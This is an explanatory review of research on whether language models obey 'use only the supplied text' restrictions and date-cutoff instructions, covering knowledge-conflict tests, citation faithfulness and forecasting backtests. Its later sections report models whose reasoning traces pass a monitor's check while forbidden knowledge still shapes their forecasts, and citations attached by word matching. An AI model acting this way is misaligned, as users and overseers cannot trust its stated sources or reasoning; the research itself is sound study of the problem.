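# Whether language models obey instructions to use only the supplied text

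## What a source restriction asks for and how it can fail

People who give a language model a document often want it to answer only from that document. A lawyer asks what a particular contract provides, even if similar contracts usually provide something else. A company wants its help desk to answer from the current manual. They usually add a line to the request such as "answer only from the text below". An explicit instruction like this is a source restriction, and the document or passages that come with the question are the supplied text. Obeying is harder than it sounds because a model can answer many questions without any document, and the instruction doesn't remove that ability.

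### Where each word of an answer comes from

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Because facts help it predict text, such as the word after "The capital of Germany is", training stores them in the parameters without anyone entering them individually. They take the form of what *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) calls statistical associations between tokens. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it has learned in training and can produce without a document.

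Mainstream language models acquire far more factual knowledge than any human reader could, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Well-known facts should therefore be the hardest to set aside when a model is told to use only the supplied text. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that when a document contradicts what a model learned, the model keeps its trained answer more often if the question concerns a popular entity.

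Software joins the supplied text to the question and the instruction in one long string, the prompt, and the model continues that string token by token without any change to its parameters. Often a search program chooses the text by finding passages relevant to the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The paper used Wikipedia as its collection, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words.

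Their notation shows why both sources bear on every word. Lightly adapted, the probability of the next token is

p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

where x is the question, z the passage, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ the tokens produced so far and θ the parameters. A source restriction makes x a sentence longer. It leaves θ as it was.

Lewis and colleagues found that their system used both retrieved passages and what it had learned in training to produce a single book title. They had it write a quiz clue for "Hemingway" and measured how much weight each passage carried at each token. A passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* carried heavy weight at the word "Sun". The weights then levelled out, which suggested that the system didn't need a passage for the rest of the title. To check, they gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the text generator without retrieval, and it completed the title. In another test, the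 system's answers depended mostly on the passages. For 82 offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, it named the 2016 holder 70% of the time when retrieving from the 2016 Wikipedia and 12% of the time when retrieving from the 2018 edition.

### One question, three documents

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) includes the question "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" The closed-book answer, which a model gives without any document, is Ukraine. Suppose a user forbids outside knowledge and attaches one of three documents.

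One document agrees with the model's own answer. It lists Ukraine's seven neighbours, including Romania and Belarus, and the obedient response is "Ukraine". A second document contradicts the model by replacing "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in the same sentence. The obedient response is then "Brazil", even though that is false, because the user asked what the document states. In the third case, the supplied text does not contain the answer, and the obedient response is to abstain and say so. Neeman and colleagues used a passage about the Hindu sage Valmiki, or no passage at all, for this case.

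A passage about Valmiki is an easy case of silence because nothing in it resembles an answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, made harder cases by removing or blurring only the key fact. If Belarus is removed from the list of Ukraine's neighbours, the passage still concerns Ukraine's borders and mentions Romania, so "Ukraine" looks like a supported answer, but the text no longer supports it. Partial silence is also common. Cheng and colleagues call a document complementary when it provides one piece of an answer and the model's memory holds the rest. For example, a list of Romania's neighbours includes Ukraine but doesn't show which of those countries borders Belarus. An obedient model would report the list and note what is missing.

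Fallback is the use of parametric knowledge where a source restriction forbids it, and the documents bring out its different forms.

Answering "Ukraine" to the Brazil passage is an example of override, in which the model gives the answer it learned in training instead of the one in the supplied text. Neeman and colleagues tested such conflicts on a model they had trained only on unaltered passages. It gave the passage's answer to 79% of questions when the passage was genuine and 67% when they had replaced the answer with a false one. Some of that 12-point drop may be due to confusion rather than override.

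Answering "Ukraine" to the Valmiki passage, or to the list without Belarus, is gap-filling, which means the model gives an answer that the supplied text lacks. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Lewis and colleagues, whose users had imposed no restriction, presented it as an advantage. Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that only copies from passages would have scored zero.

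When the supplied document agrees with the model's parametric knowledge, fallback to that knowledge can leave no trace. Hidden influence is the case where parametric knowledge shapes an answer without appearing in it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Germany as an example. A model may take the answer "Berlin" from a document and cite that document, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then find a document that agrees. The answer and citation are the same in both cases.

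### Three standards of obedience

What counts as obeying depends on how much the user demands, and the sources use at least three standards, which deserve separate names.

*Matching* requires only that the final answer be the one the text gives, or that the model abstain if the text gives none. *Grounding* requires that the text support every claim in the response. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, applies this standard to each step of a model's reasoning and accepts claims that are "supported by or logically derivable from the context". The response "Brazil, the largest country in South America" matches the Brazil passage but is not grounded, because the passage contains nothing about size or continent. *Independence* requires that the model give the same answer it would have given if it had never learned the facts.

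A response can match and be grounded without being independent. For example, the agreeing sentence about Ukraine might be on page 60 of a long report, and the model might answer "Ukraine" from its training without using that page. A support checker, a program or model that judges whether a text supports a claim, would find the sentence and pass the answer. But the same model would have abstained if it had not learned that piece of geography in training.

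In that example the user loses nothing. The situation is different when the search software delivers two passages, one with the Ukraine sentence and one with the Brazil sentence. The first passage fully supports the answer "Ukraine, according to the first passage". But a model with no knowledge of geography would have had no reason to ignore the second passage, and should have reported the disagreement. Here the model has used its parametric knowledge to choose between the passages, and the user cannot see that from the answer.

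Wallat and colleagues propose a slightly different condition for citations, that the document must both support the statement and have a causal effect on it. Given a short, clear passage about Ukraine, a model ignorant of geography would read "Ukraine" off the page, so that answer meets the independence standard even if the actual model produced it from memory. It would then fail Wallat and colleagues' condition, which concerns how the model produced the answer. The natural test for both conditions is to change the relevant fact in the document, as the Brazil passage does, and see whether the answer changes.

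Wallat and colleagues ran a different test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, pasted them into other documents and asked again. When the model repeated a phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. This suggests that the model often attached citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the model answered from memory, since the original source could still be among the passages, and the test covered only one model.

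### Grounded and true

The Brazil answer is grounded and false, but models also give correct information that the passage doesn't support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked where the band One Direction are from. It gave the answer in its passage, London, and then added Mullingar. Adlakha and colleagues accept the addition as correct, but nothing in the passage supports it.

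A test of factual accuracy is a poor test of obedience. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) criticizes geography evaluations for not distinguishing a model that used the supplied brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right. Its benchmark labels each claim by both source and correctness. Checking only whether the source supports each claim is not enough to test accuracy, because every sentence copied from an outdated manual will pass, even if it is no longer true.

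Adlakha and colleagues had people compare 544 responses from four models with a passage relevant to the question. The passage fully supported 85% of the responses, partly supported 9% and did not support the rest. The instruction was only to answer "given the following passages" and did not ban other knowledge, so the figures describe the models' default behavior and don't quite measure obedience to a source restriction.

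### Where a reasonable user would draw the line

A model cannot literally obey the instruction "use only this text." Suppose the passage states that Ukraine borders Belarus, and the question asks what borders Belarus. To answer, the model needs to know English and to understand that if one country borders another, the reverse is also true. It learned both in training. People also use background knowledge when they read. Nobody can switch off a model's knowledge of facts and keep its knowledge of language. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as entangled across the same billions of parameters, and partly for that reason it proposes a new way of training that keeps many facts in an external database.

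A sensible user who restricts a model to a supplied text still lets it use whatever knowledge it needs to understand that text, but not add information to it. One workable test is whether a reader who knows the language and everyday life, but has never studied the subject, could reach the answer from the document. Under this test, the model may recognise synonyms and do arithmetic on the document's figures, but it breaks the restriction if it gives a date the document never mentions.

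Some cases are still hard to judge. If the passage refers to "the country governed from Kyiv", a model needs an outside fact to name Ukraine. Most users would welcome the name, but a lawyer establishing who signed a treaty might not. The safest response gives the name and says that it is not in the text.

### The first measurements

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI made an early measurement of the problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. About 12% of the test requests from OpenAI's customers were "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising an article or answering a question about it, where the output should contain only information from the input. Hired labellers judged whether each response to these tasks contained invented content. They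 found it in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's, pooled across model sizes.

Those figures are now out of date, and they were rough even at the time. The task often implied the restriction without stating it. The labelling guide listed "only use information from input" under truthfulness, which conflates being grounded in the text with being true and would have left a labeller unsure how to judge the Brazil passage. The guide also exempted "facts about the world" from a separate rule against assuming extra context, so OpenAI was already having trouble deciding what outside information to allow. A yes-or-no label for invented content also cannot capture hidden influence.

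A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made an explicit instruction part of the definition. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when someone tells the model to use only the given context and it makes up extra information. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding such hallucinations, though GPT-4 itself did part of the scoring.

In a stricter, current test, Zhang and colleagues asked 39 models each question twice, once with a passage containing the key fact and once with that fact missing, and told them to answer solely from the passage. Thirty-five of the models erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained. Depending on the model, 12% to 85% of the unanswerable questions got an answer, averaged over the test's four parts. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, was 33%. These rates aren't comparable with the 21% from 2022,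 because OpenAI sampled ordinary customer requests, while Zhang and colleagues built passages to draw out unsupported answers. The test also covered only models with downloadable weights, which excludes the leading commercial systems.

Their closest measure of gap-filling is how often a model gives the true answer when the passage doesn't contain it. Every model did this sometimes, and within most model families the larger ones did it more. The measure probably undercounts gap-filling, since a model that fills the gap with an outdated or mistaken memory gives a wrong answer, which isn't counted.

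## The view that current models obey the restriction

The view that current models obey a source restriction rests mainly on evidence that recent models usually give the answer stated in a passage, even when it is false and they learned the true one in training. Researchers once believed the opposite, which defenders of the view can attribute to early tests that used older models and clumsily altered passages, and that didn't tell the models to ignore what they knew. However, Zhang and colleagues found that models often invent or recall an answer when the passage lacks one.

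### Where the belief in stubborn models came from

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early test that used software to replace the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

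They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a large question-answering dataset, kept its original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on NewsQA, which is about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. To compare conditions they used a memorization ratio,

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and pₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 29.5% on the questions it had trained on and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in its training set. It also rose with size. On familiar material it went from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

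That trend looked worrying because later models are much larger. But these systems differed from a modern assistant in more than size. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned T5, an earlier text generator, to answer questions, and they gave it no instruction about which source to trust. They had also trained it on whatever passage a search program returned, and models trained with a worse search program later ignored passages more often. Training on passages that always contained the answer kept the ratio very low. When they added passages with swapped names to the ordinary training set, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The training therefore seems to have caused much of the models' tendency to ignore passages.

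### Fluent passages and real documents

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the altered passages were also to blame, because swapping one name leaves the rest of the text pointing to the old answer. In one of their examples, a sentence names London as the capital of the USA but then mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C.

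To build more convincing false passages, they first asked each of eight models a question without a document and had it write its answer with supporting background. They then picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a realistic passage in its favour. One such passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website as proof. A support checker confirmed that each passage backed its answer. To keep only firmly held answers, they dropped any question on which a model changed its mind after reading its own background text. Finally, the model chose between its old answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

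PopQA is a set of about 14,000 short questions about people, places and works. ChatGPT was given two false passages for each question and none supporting its trained answer. Where it chose either its trained answer or the passages' answer, it kept the trained one 3.7% of the time and followed the passages about 96% of the time. GPT-4 kept its trained answer 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM2 15.8%. All three models had kept their trained answers much more often when the passages only had names swapped.

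Xie and colleagues' prompt asked the models to answer from the information given "and your knowledge". ChatGPT could therefore have given its trained answer, but it usually followed the documents instead. This favors the view, since a ban on outside knowledge should make it do so even more often. But the prompt contained no such ban, so the 96% figure measures how often ChatGPT followed the documents, not whether it obeys an instruction to use only them.

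When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its trained answer and one contradicting it, however, it chose the trained answer more than 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. The prompt here left out the words "and your knowledge". As with the Ukraine and Brazil passages, a model's memory can influence which document it relies on, so good results with one document don't guarantee good results with several.

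Both of these tests mainly used false passages to override correct answers, whereas people usually supply documents to correct or update a model. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this more usual case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked five models questions from six datasets without documents, kept the questions that each model got wrong, and then supplied a real passage containing the right answer. For example, a model answered malaria when asked which disease Tesla contracted in 1873, and was then given a passage that reports cholera. For four of the datasets, the prompt told the model to answer "by extracting information directly from the context", which is close to a source restriction but doesn't forbid anything.

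Kortukov and colleagues concluded that ignoring retrieved documents is "not a significant practical problem" for language models. In their tests, Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, kept its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset. The larger Mixtral-8x7B did so in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.5%, although it reached 12% on one set of trivia questions.

The models still gave the correct answer only about 77% of the time for Llama2-7B and Mixtral, and 81% for GPT-3.5. Fallback doesn't seem to explain most of the shortfall. The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's other apparent errors on Natural Questions and found that 42 were in the wrong format, 23 were actually correct, and only 4 contained an answer absent from the passage.

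Memory did interfere when a model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. One passage names Coldplay as the headline act of a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest. A model that had answered Beyoncé without the passage gave the same answer after reading it. The researchers then added each model's wrong answer to the prompt under the label "Unrelated text". With this addition, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on Natural Questions 12.5% of the time, up from 1.4%.

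### The same document under opposite instructions

None of these tests explicitly banned outside knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models with an explicit ban. It aimed to reconcile the two earlier findings, which it reports as models keeping 47% of their trained answers in the 2021 test and following 96% of documents in the 2023 test. The 47% is hard to match to the rates Longpre and colleagues report, which vary far too much for a single figure to represent them.

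Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions, 150 each about obscure, moderately known and famous subjects, with fame measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, the study created a false one-sentence document by replacing the correct answer with a random entity of a suitable kind. In one document, David Nutter replaces Gus Trikonis as the director of an obscure film.

Three conditions contained no instruction about which source to trust. In the simplest, the false sentence came directly before the question. In another, the prompt first restated the model's closed-book answer with the words "You said". In the third, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again.

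Another experiment used 100 questions and changed only the instruction. The restrictive prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and continued with "Do not use any prior knowledge" and "Only use what the document says". The opposite prompt asked for an answer "based on your own knowledge", said the document "may contain errors" and ended "Use your own knowledge, not the document."

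The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns leave out replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the one the model learned in training.

| Model | Document alone | Reminder of its answer | Answer in an earlier turn | Document only | Own knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
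| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

Under the restriction, none of the five models gave its trained answer to any of the 100 questions. The last column shows that the models had trained answers to give, at least for many of the questions. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the same false sentence only 6.1% of the time. DeepSeek still followed it 70.8% of the time, so its perfect score under the restriction may reflect a general tendency to defer to documents as much as obedience.

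The restriction contributed less than the contrast between the last two columns suggests. GPT-5.5 and Claude already followed a document more than 98% of the time without it, so there was little to improve. Llama's results are better evidence that the restriction has an effect. Without it, Llama followed the false sentence only 72% of the time when the subject was famous, but it gave no answers from its training once the prompt forbade outside knowledge. Some of its earlier resistance was sensible, because the random draw produced absurd sentences, including one that made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

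Most of the models were less likely to follow the document once they had already answered the question. GPT-5.5 fell from 98.4% with the document alone to 84.0% when its own earlier answer was in the conversation, although a reminder within a single prompt had almost no effect on it. DeepSeek fell to 53.4%, partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in that condition.

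The subject's fame mattered most in the same condition. GPT-5.5 followed the document 94.6% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.0% on famous ones. (The paper's discussion attributes the 94.6% to well-known facts, but its results table shows the opposite.) In a regression across all the questions, each unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, though the effect was not robust for Gemini.

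Jeripity Venkata did not test the restriction after the model had already given an answer. People often ask a question, doubt the reply, then paste in a document and write "use only this". The study doesn't show whether the restriction would bring GPT-5.5 back from 84% to 100% in that situation.

These results also qualify the favorable results on real documents. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that the models had got wrong, and models may give up wrong answers more easily than right ones. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong without one and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

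### How much a score of 100% proves

The paper's main table gives 100% for every model under the restriction, but the caption of another table says the rates are all at least 91%. The omitted replies probably explain the difference, because the second table, which breaks the results down by fame, counts every reply, including those that gave neither answer. The published chi-square statistics imply that between 96 and 100 of the 100 replies from each model followed the document. The rest gave neither answer, so omitting them barely changes the result under the restriction.

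Excluding replies that gave neither answer matters more for the own-knowledge prompt. Gemini's published rate of 11.8% is 6 replies out of 51, with the other 49 left out. If every reply counts, the range across the five models drops from 6–71% to 5–63%. The contrast between the two instructions remains very large, but Gemini gave its trained answer in 45 of 100 replies, rather than the nearly nine in ten that the published rate might suggest.

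A model that doesn't lapse on any of 100 questions may also still fail occasionally. A model that lapsed on 3% of such questions would have about a 5% chance of showing no lapses in 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. And many of the 100 questions may not have tested the restriction. On the full set of 450, the models' closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. When a model didn't know the answer, it had no correct memory to ignore, though it may have had a wrong one.

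The task was also about as easy as possible, because each document was one blunt sentence that answered the question in nearly the same words. The model had nothing to search for or piece together. Since every document contained an answer, the test could show whether a model replaced that answer with outside knowledge, but not whether it would use outside knowledge to fill in an answer the text lacked.

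The result meets the matching standard but doesn't establish grounding. The scoring program searched each reply for the expected name, so it would probably have passed a reply that named David Nutter and then added details of his career from memory.

The answers to these particular questions also nearly meet the independence standard, since a model with no training data about the film would have answered "David Nutter" too. This is because the supplied text is a single sentence, which leaves little for parametric knowledge to influence. With a longer text, a model has to select which parts are relevant and which of two conflicting statements to use. GPT-4's preference for passages that agreed with its trained answers suggests that parametric knowledge can affect those choices.

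### Tests on other models

Later work supports the claim that instructions largely determine whether a model relies on the supplied text or its own knowledge. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models the same false passages under several prompts. Asked whom Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly without a passage. It also answered correctly with a false passage when the prompt told it to use both sources and give the answer it believed. When the prompt instead told it to check the passage first and base its answer primarily on it, o4-mini gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro. Across 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training cutoffs, that change of prompt raised the rate of adopting false answers from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1.

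Another prompt told five models to prefer the passage whenever it conflicted with their own knowledge. On questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, all five adopted about 97% of the false answers. This is weaker evidence of obedience than its closeness to the 100% result suggests. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about these events, so they had little knowledge to override. The prompt also let them use their own knowledge when the passage was insufficient, which a source restriction forbids.

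Lai and Huang tested a true restriction, an instruction to answer "using ONLY the provided context". On events after its knowledge cutoff, o4-mini adopted false answers under this prompt about as often as when it was told to check the passage first (94%). That rate is high, but below the perfect score in the one-sentence test.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) is the closest replication that uses facts models are likely to know. Wang and Liu told models to "Use only the CSV tables below". They made two versions of a football database, one real and one with altered facts such as national capitals, clubs' home countries and players' birth dates. They asked 214 matched questions about each version, without telling the models which one they had.

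On questions that needed only one row of one table, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite both scored 100% on the altered database. This confirms the one-sentence result on two more models and in a slightly harder setting, because the tables also contained irrelevant rows. When GPT-5.4-Mini had to link several tables, it scored 95% on the real database and 85% on the altered one. When it also had to take steps such as ordering events or comparing records, it scored 77% and 58%. Gemini's scores fell less, from about 95% to 89% on both kinds of question.

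Harder questions also cause ordinary mistakes, but those should affect both databases about equally, so the gap between the two versions points to memory. Wang and Liu did not ask the questions without tables or count how many wrong answers matched the real facts, so they cannot say how much of the gap comes from models falling back on memory. In many of the explanations they read for changed answers, the model justified its answer with real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table. Both commercial models are lightweight versions, so a stronger model might do better. Among the open models tested, larger ones scored higher on the altered database but still lost accuracy when the tables contradicted familiar facts.

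## The view that the restriction changes what models say but not what they use

People who think a source restriction mainly changes a model's wording argue that good scores on short documents can't rule out hidden influence from the model's training. Their best evidence comes from a related instruction, which tells a model to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date. Researchers can then ask about events whose outcomes the model has already read about, and check whether it answers as if it hadn't.

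Researchers want this instruction to work so that they can test a model's forecasts on past events, which is much quicker than waiting for new ones. The model's training text, which runs up to a date called the training cutoff, may include how those events turned out. If a sentence in the prompt could make the model forecast as if its cutoff were earlier, researchers could test it on almost any period of history.

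### Turning back the clock

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote two prompts of this kind and tried both on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, with three sets of questions. One prompt told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year, and that it must ignore later facts "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now".

The first set has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who the US president is. The second asks for the meanings of 303 words. With a limit around 2010, for instance, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not a video app. The third has 689 questions about the consequences of later events. Average success was 82.5% on the facts, 70.0% on the word meanings and 19.2% on the consequences.

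The Tokyo Olympics show why consequences are harder. The organisers scheduled the Games for 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. A model with a limit of 2018 should therefore give 2020 as the year of the Games, even though it learned 2021 in training. To obey, it has to connect the 2021 date to a pandemic that the question never mentions, place the pandemic after the limit, and work out what people expected in 2018. If the question were about the pandemic itself, the model would only have to answer that it had no information about one.

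The answer "2021" is at least a visible lapse. If an investor asked the same model whether to buy Tokyo hotels ahead of the Games, it might advise against it and give sensible reasons, and nobody could tell from the reply that knowledge of the pandemic had shaped the advice.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. Among models that don't reason in this way, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 13% to 15% and GPT-4o on 14% to 20%. The 19.2% average is a poor guide to current models, because most of them reason. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For one question, the model has to predict, as if in 2021, how NVIDIA's shares would do in 2023, and the expected answer is "gradual growth".

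The scoring affects the results too. For facts and consequences, Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the date limit made the model change its answer. For word meanings, the model's definition under the date limit only had to be closer to the old sense than its usual definition was, so it could pass without being right.

### Recall before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran these questions in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* and found that it helps to prompt the model to write one or two short sentences before its answer. In "self-recall", the model states its own date limit. In "question-recall", it lists facts relevant to the question, with their years. The table gives the percentage of the consequence questions on which each model chose the answer that fits the limit.

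| Model | Date limit alone | Limit plus step-by-step reasoning | Limit plus self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The two recall sentences raised every score, but each model still failed on at least 29% of the questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning aloud brings up later events, which then influence the answer. The success of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 is hard to reconcile with this explanation, unless training a model to reason has a different effect from asking an ordinary model to do it.

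The retest also casts doubt on the original 19.2%. With the date limit alone, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the questions, which is enough to count as success by the looser measure. Gao and colleagues had reported 14% for the same model and prompt. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer without a limit, and they describe the questions as having four options, while the earlier paper describes two. Those changes may explain part of the gap.

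In another test, they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a memory limit set between zero and nine years before the event. Llama could date every event correctly without the limit. It answered "No", as the limit required, 72.0% of the time with the limit alone and 89.5% with both recall sentences.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model set its knowledge aside. One question asks whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador, and the model must answer as if its knowledge ended in December 2020. Asai and colleagues print a step-by-step reply in which the model writes that the country's assembly voted for the measure on 9 June 2021, then says it has no information about events after 2020 and answers "No". In a question-recall reply, it writes that there was no public information about such a step in 2020, "but plans were discussed",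 and again answers "No". Both replies count as successes, but the paper warns that recall prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

### Feigned and real ignorance

Probabilities can show that a model was influenced by information it was told to ignore, even when its yes-or-no answers do not. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have seen the outcome in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the outcome. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. The researchers reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models should forecast both groups equally well.

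They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. None came, so it scored (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. It gave 45% to a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by the start of 2025, which did happen, and scored (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

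Without a date limit, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, where they did little better than answering 50% every time. A fully effective instruction would have removed that gap, but this one closed 48% of it, leaving roughly 0.07 points. The reduction was 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data includes so much about elections and wars.

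The older questions might have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, a gap of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the gap without the date-limit instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was about half as large, but still around six times the human one.

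But the human check has a weakness. Metaculus users had the news of the week in which they made each forecast, whereas a model that perfectly obeyed the instruction would forecast everything from January 2023. Events in 2023 are easier to foresee from that date than events in 2025, so even perfect obedience could produce a gap.

Such an effect can be large. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points relative to human forecasts. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Since 0.061 is close to the 0.07 that Li and colleagues found left over, comparing older and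 newer questions isn't enough to show that models disobeyed the instruction.

Li and colleagues have better evidence from comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training ran past the events, to January 2025, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September 2024. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. The difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap, because both models answered the same ones. DeepSeek doesn't seem to be the better forecaster either, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions that neither model could have seen.

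Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from background news rather than the outcomes themselves. But the instruction also ruled out the news of autumn 2024, so DeepSeek used knowledge it should have ignored either way. This is the strongest result in the paper, though it comes from only one pair of models and three months of questions. Elsewhere, the paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024. If that date is right, some of the outcomes may have come too late to be in its training data.

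Partial influence is enough to matter. Zhang and Stadie model it as a pull on the forecast. If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome, the Brier score improves by

b × w(2 − w)

where b is the score of the honest forecast. Suppose a model would honestly give 40% to an event that later happened, for a score of 0.36. If memory pulls it halfway to certainty, it answers 70% and scores 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would have got from knowing the outcome outright. Yet 70% looks like an ordinary judgment.

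To test this, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. The copy that had read the outcomes forecast better, and its advantage grew from zero to 0.063 points as the number of documents per question rose from 0 to 64. They then compared leading models with others that couldn't have known the outcomes, and found a clear sign of memorized outcomes only in GPT-5.5. Five other models whose raw scores had looked suspicious showed no significant sign. These tests could have missed smaller effects, and they measured inflated forecasting scores, not whether models obey a date limit.

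### What a clean reasoning trace is worth

A user might try to detect hidden influence by reading the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to search the traces on the older questions for references to anything after the date limit. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 94% of a sample of 36.

Almost every trace passed, with rates of 98.8% for the three reasoning models and 98.2% for the other six. The gaps between older and newer questions remained and were larger for the reasoning models. When the prompt asked for a forecast without written reasoning, the gap was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. When it asked for reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

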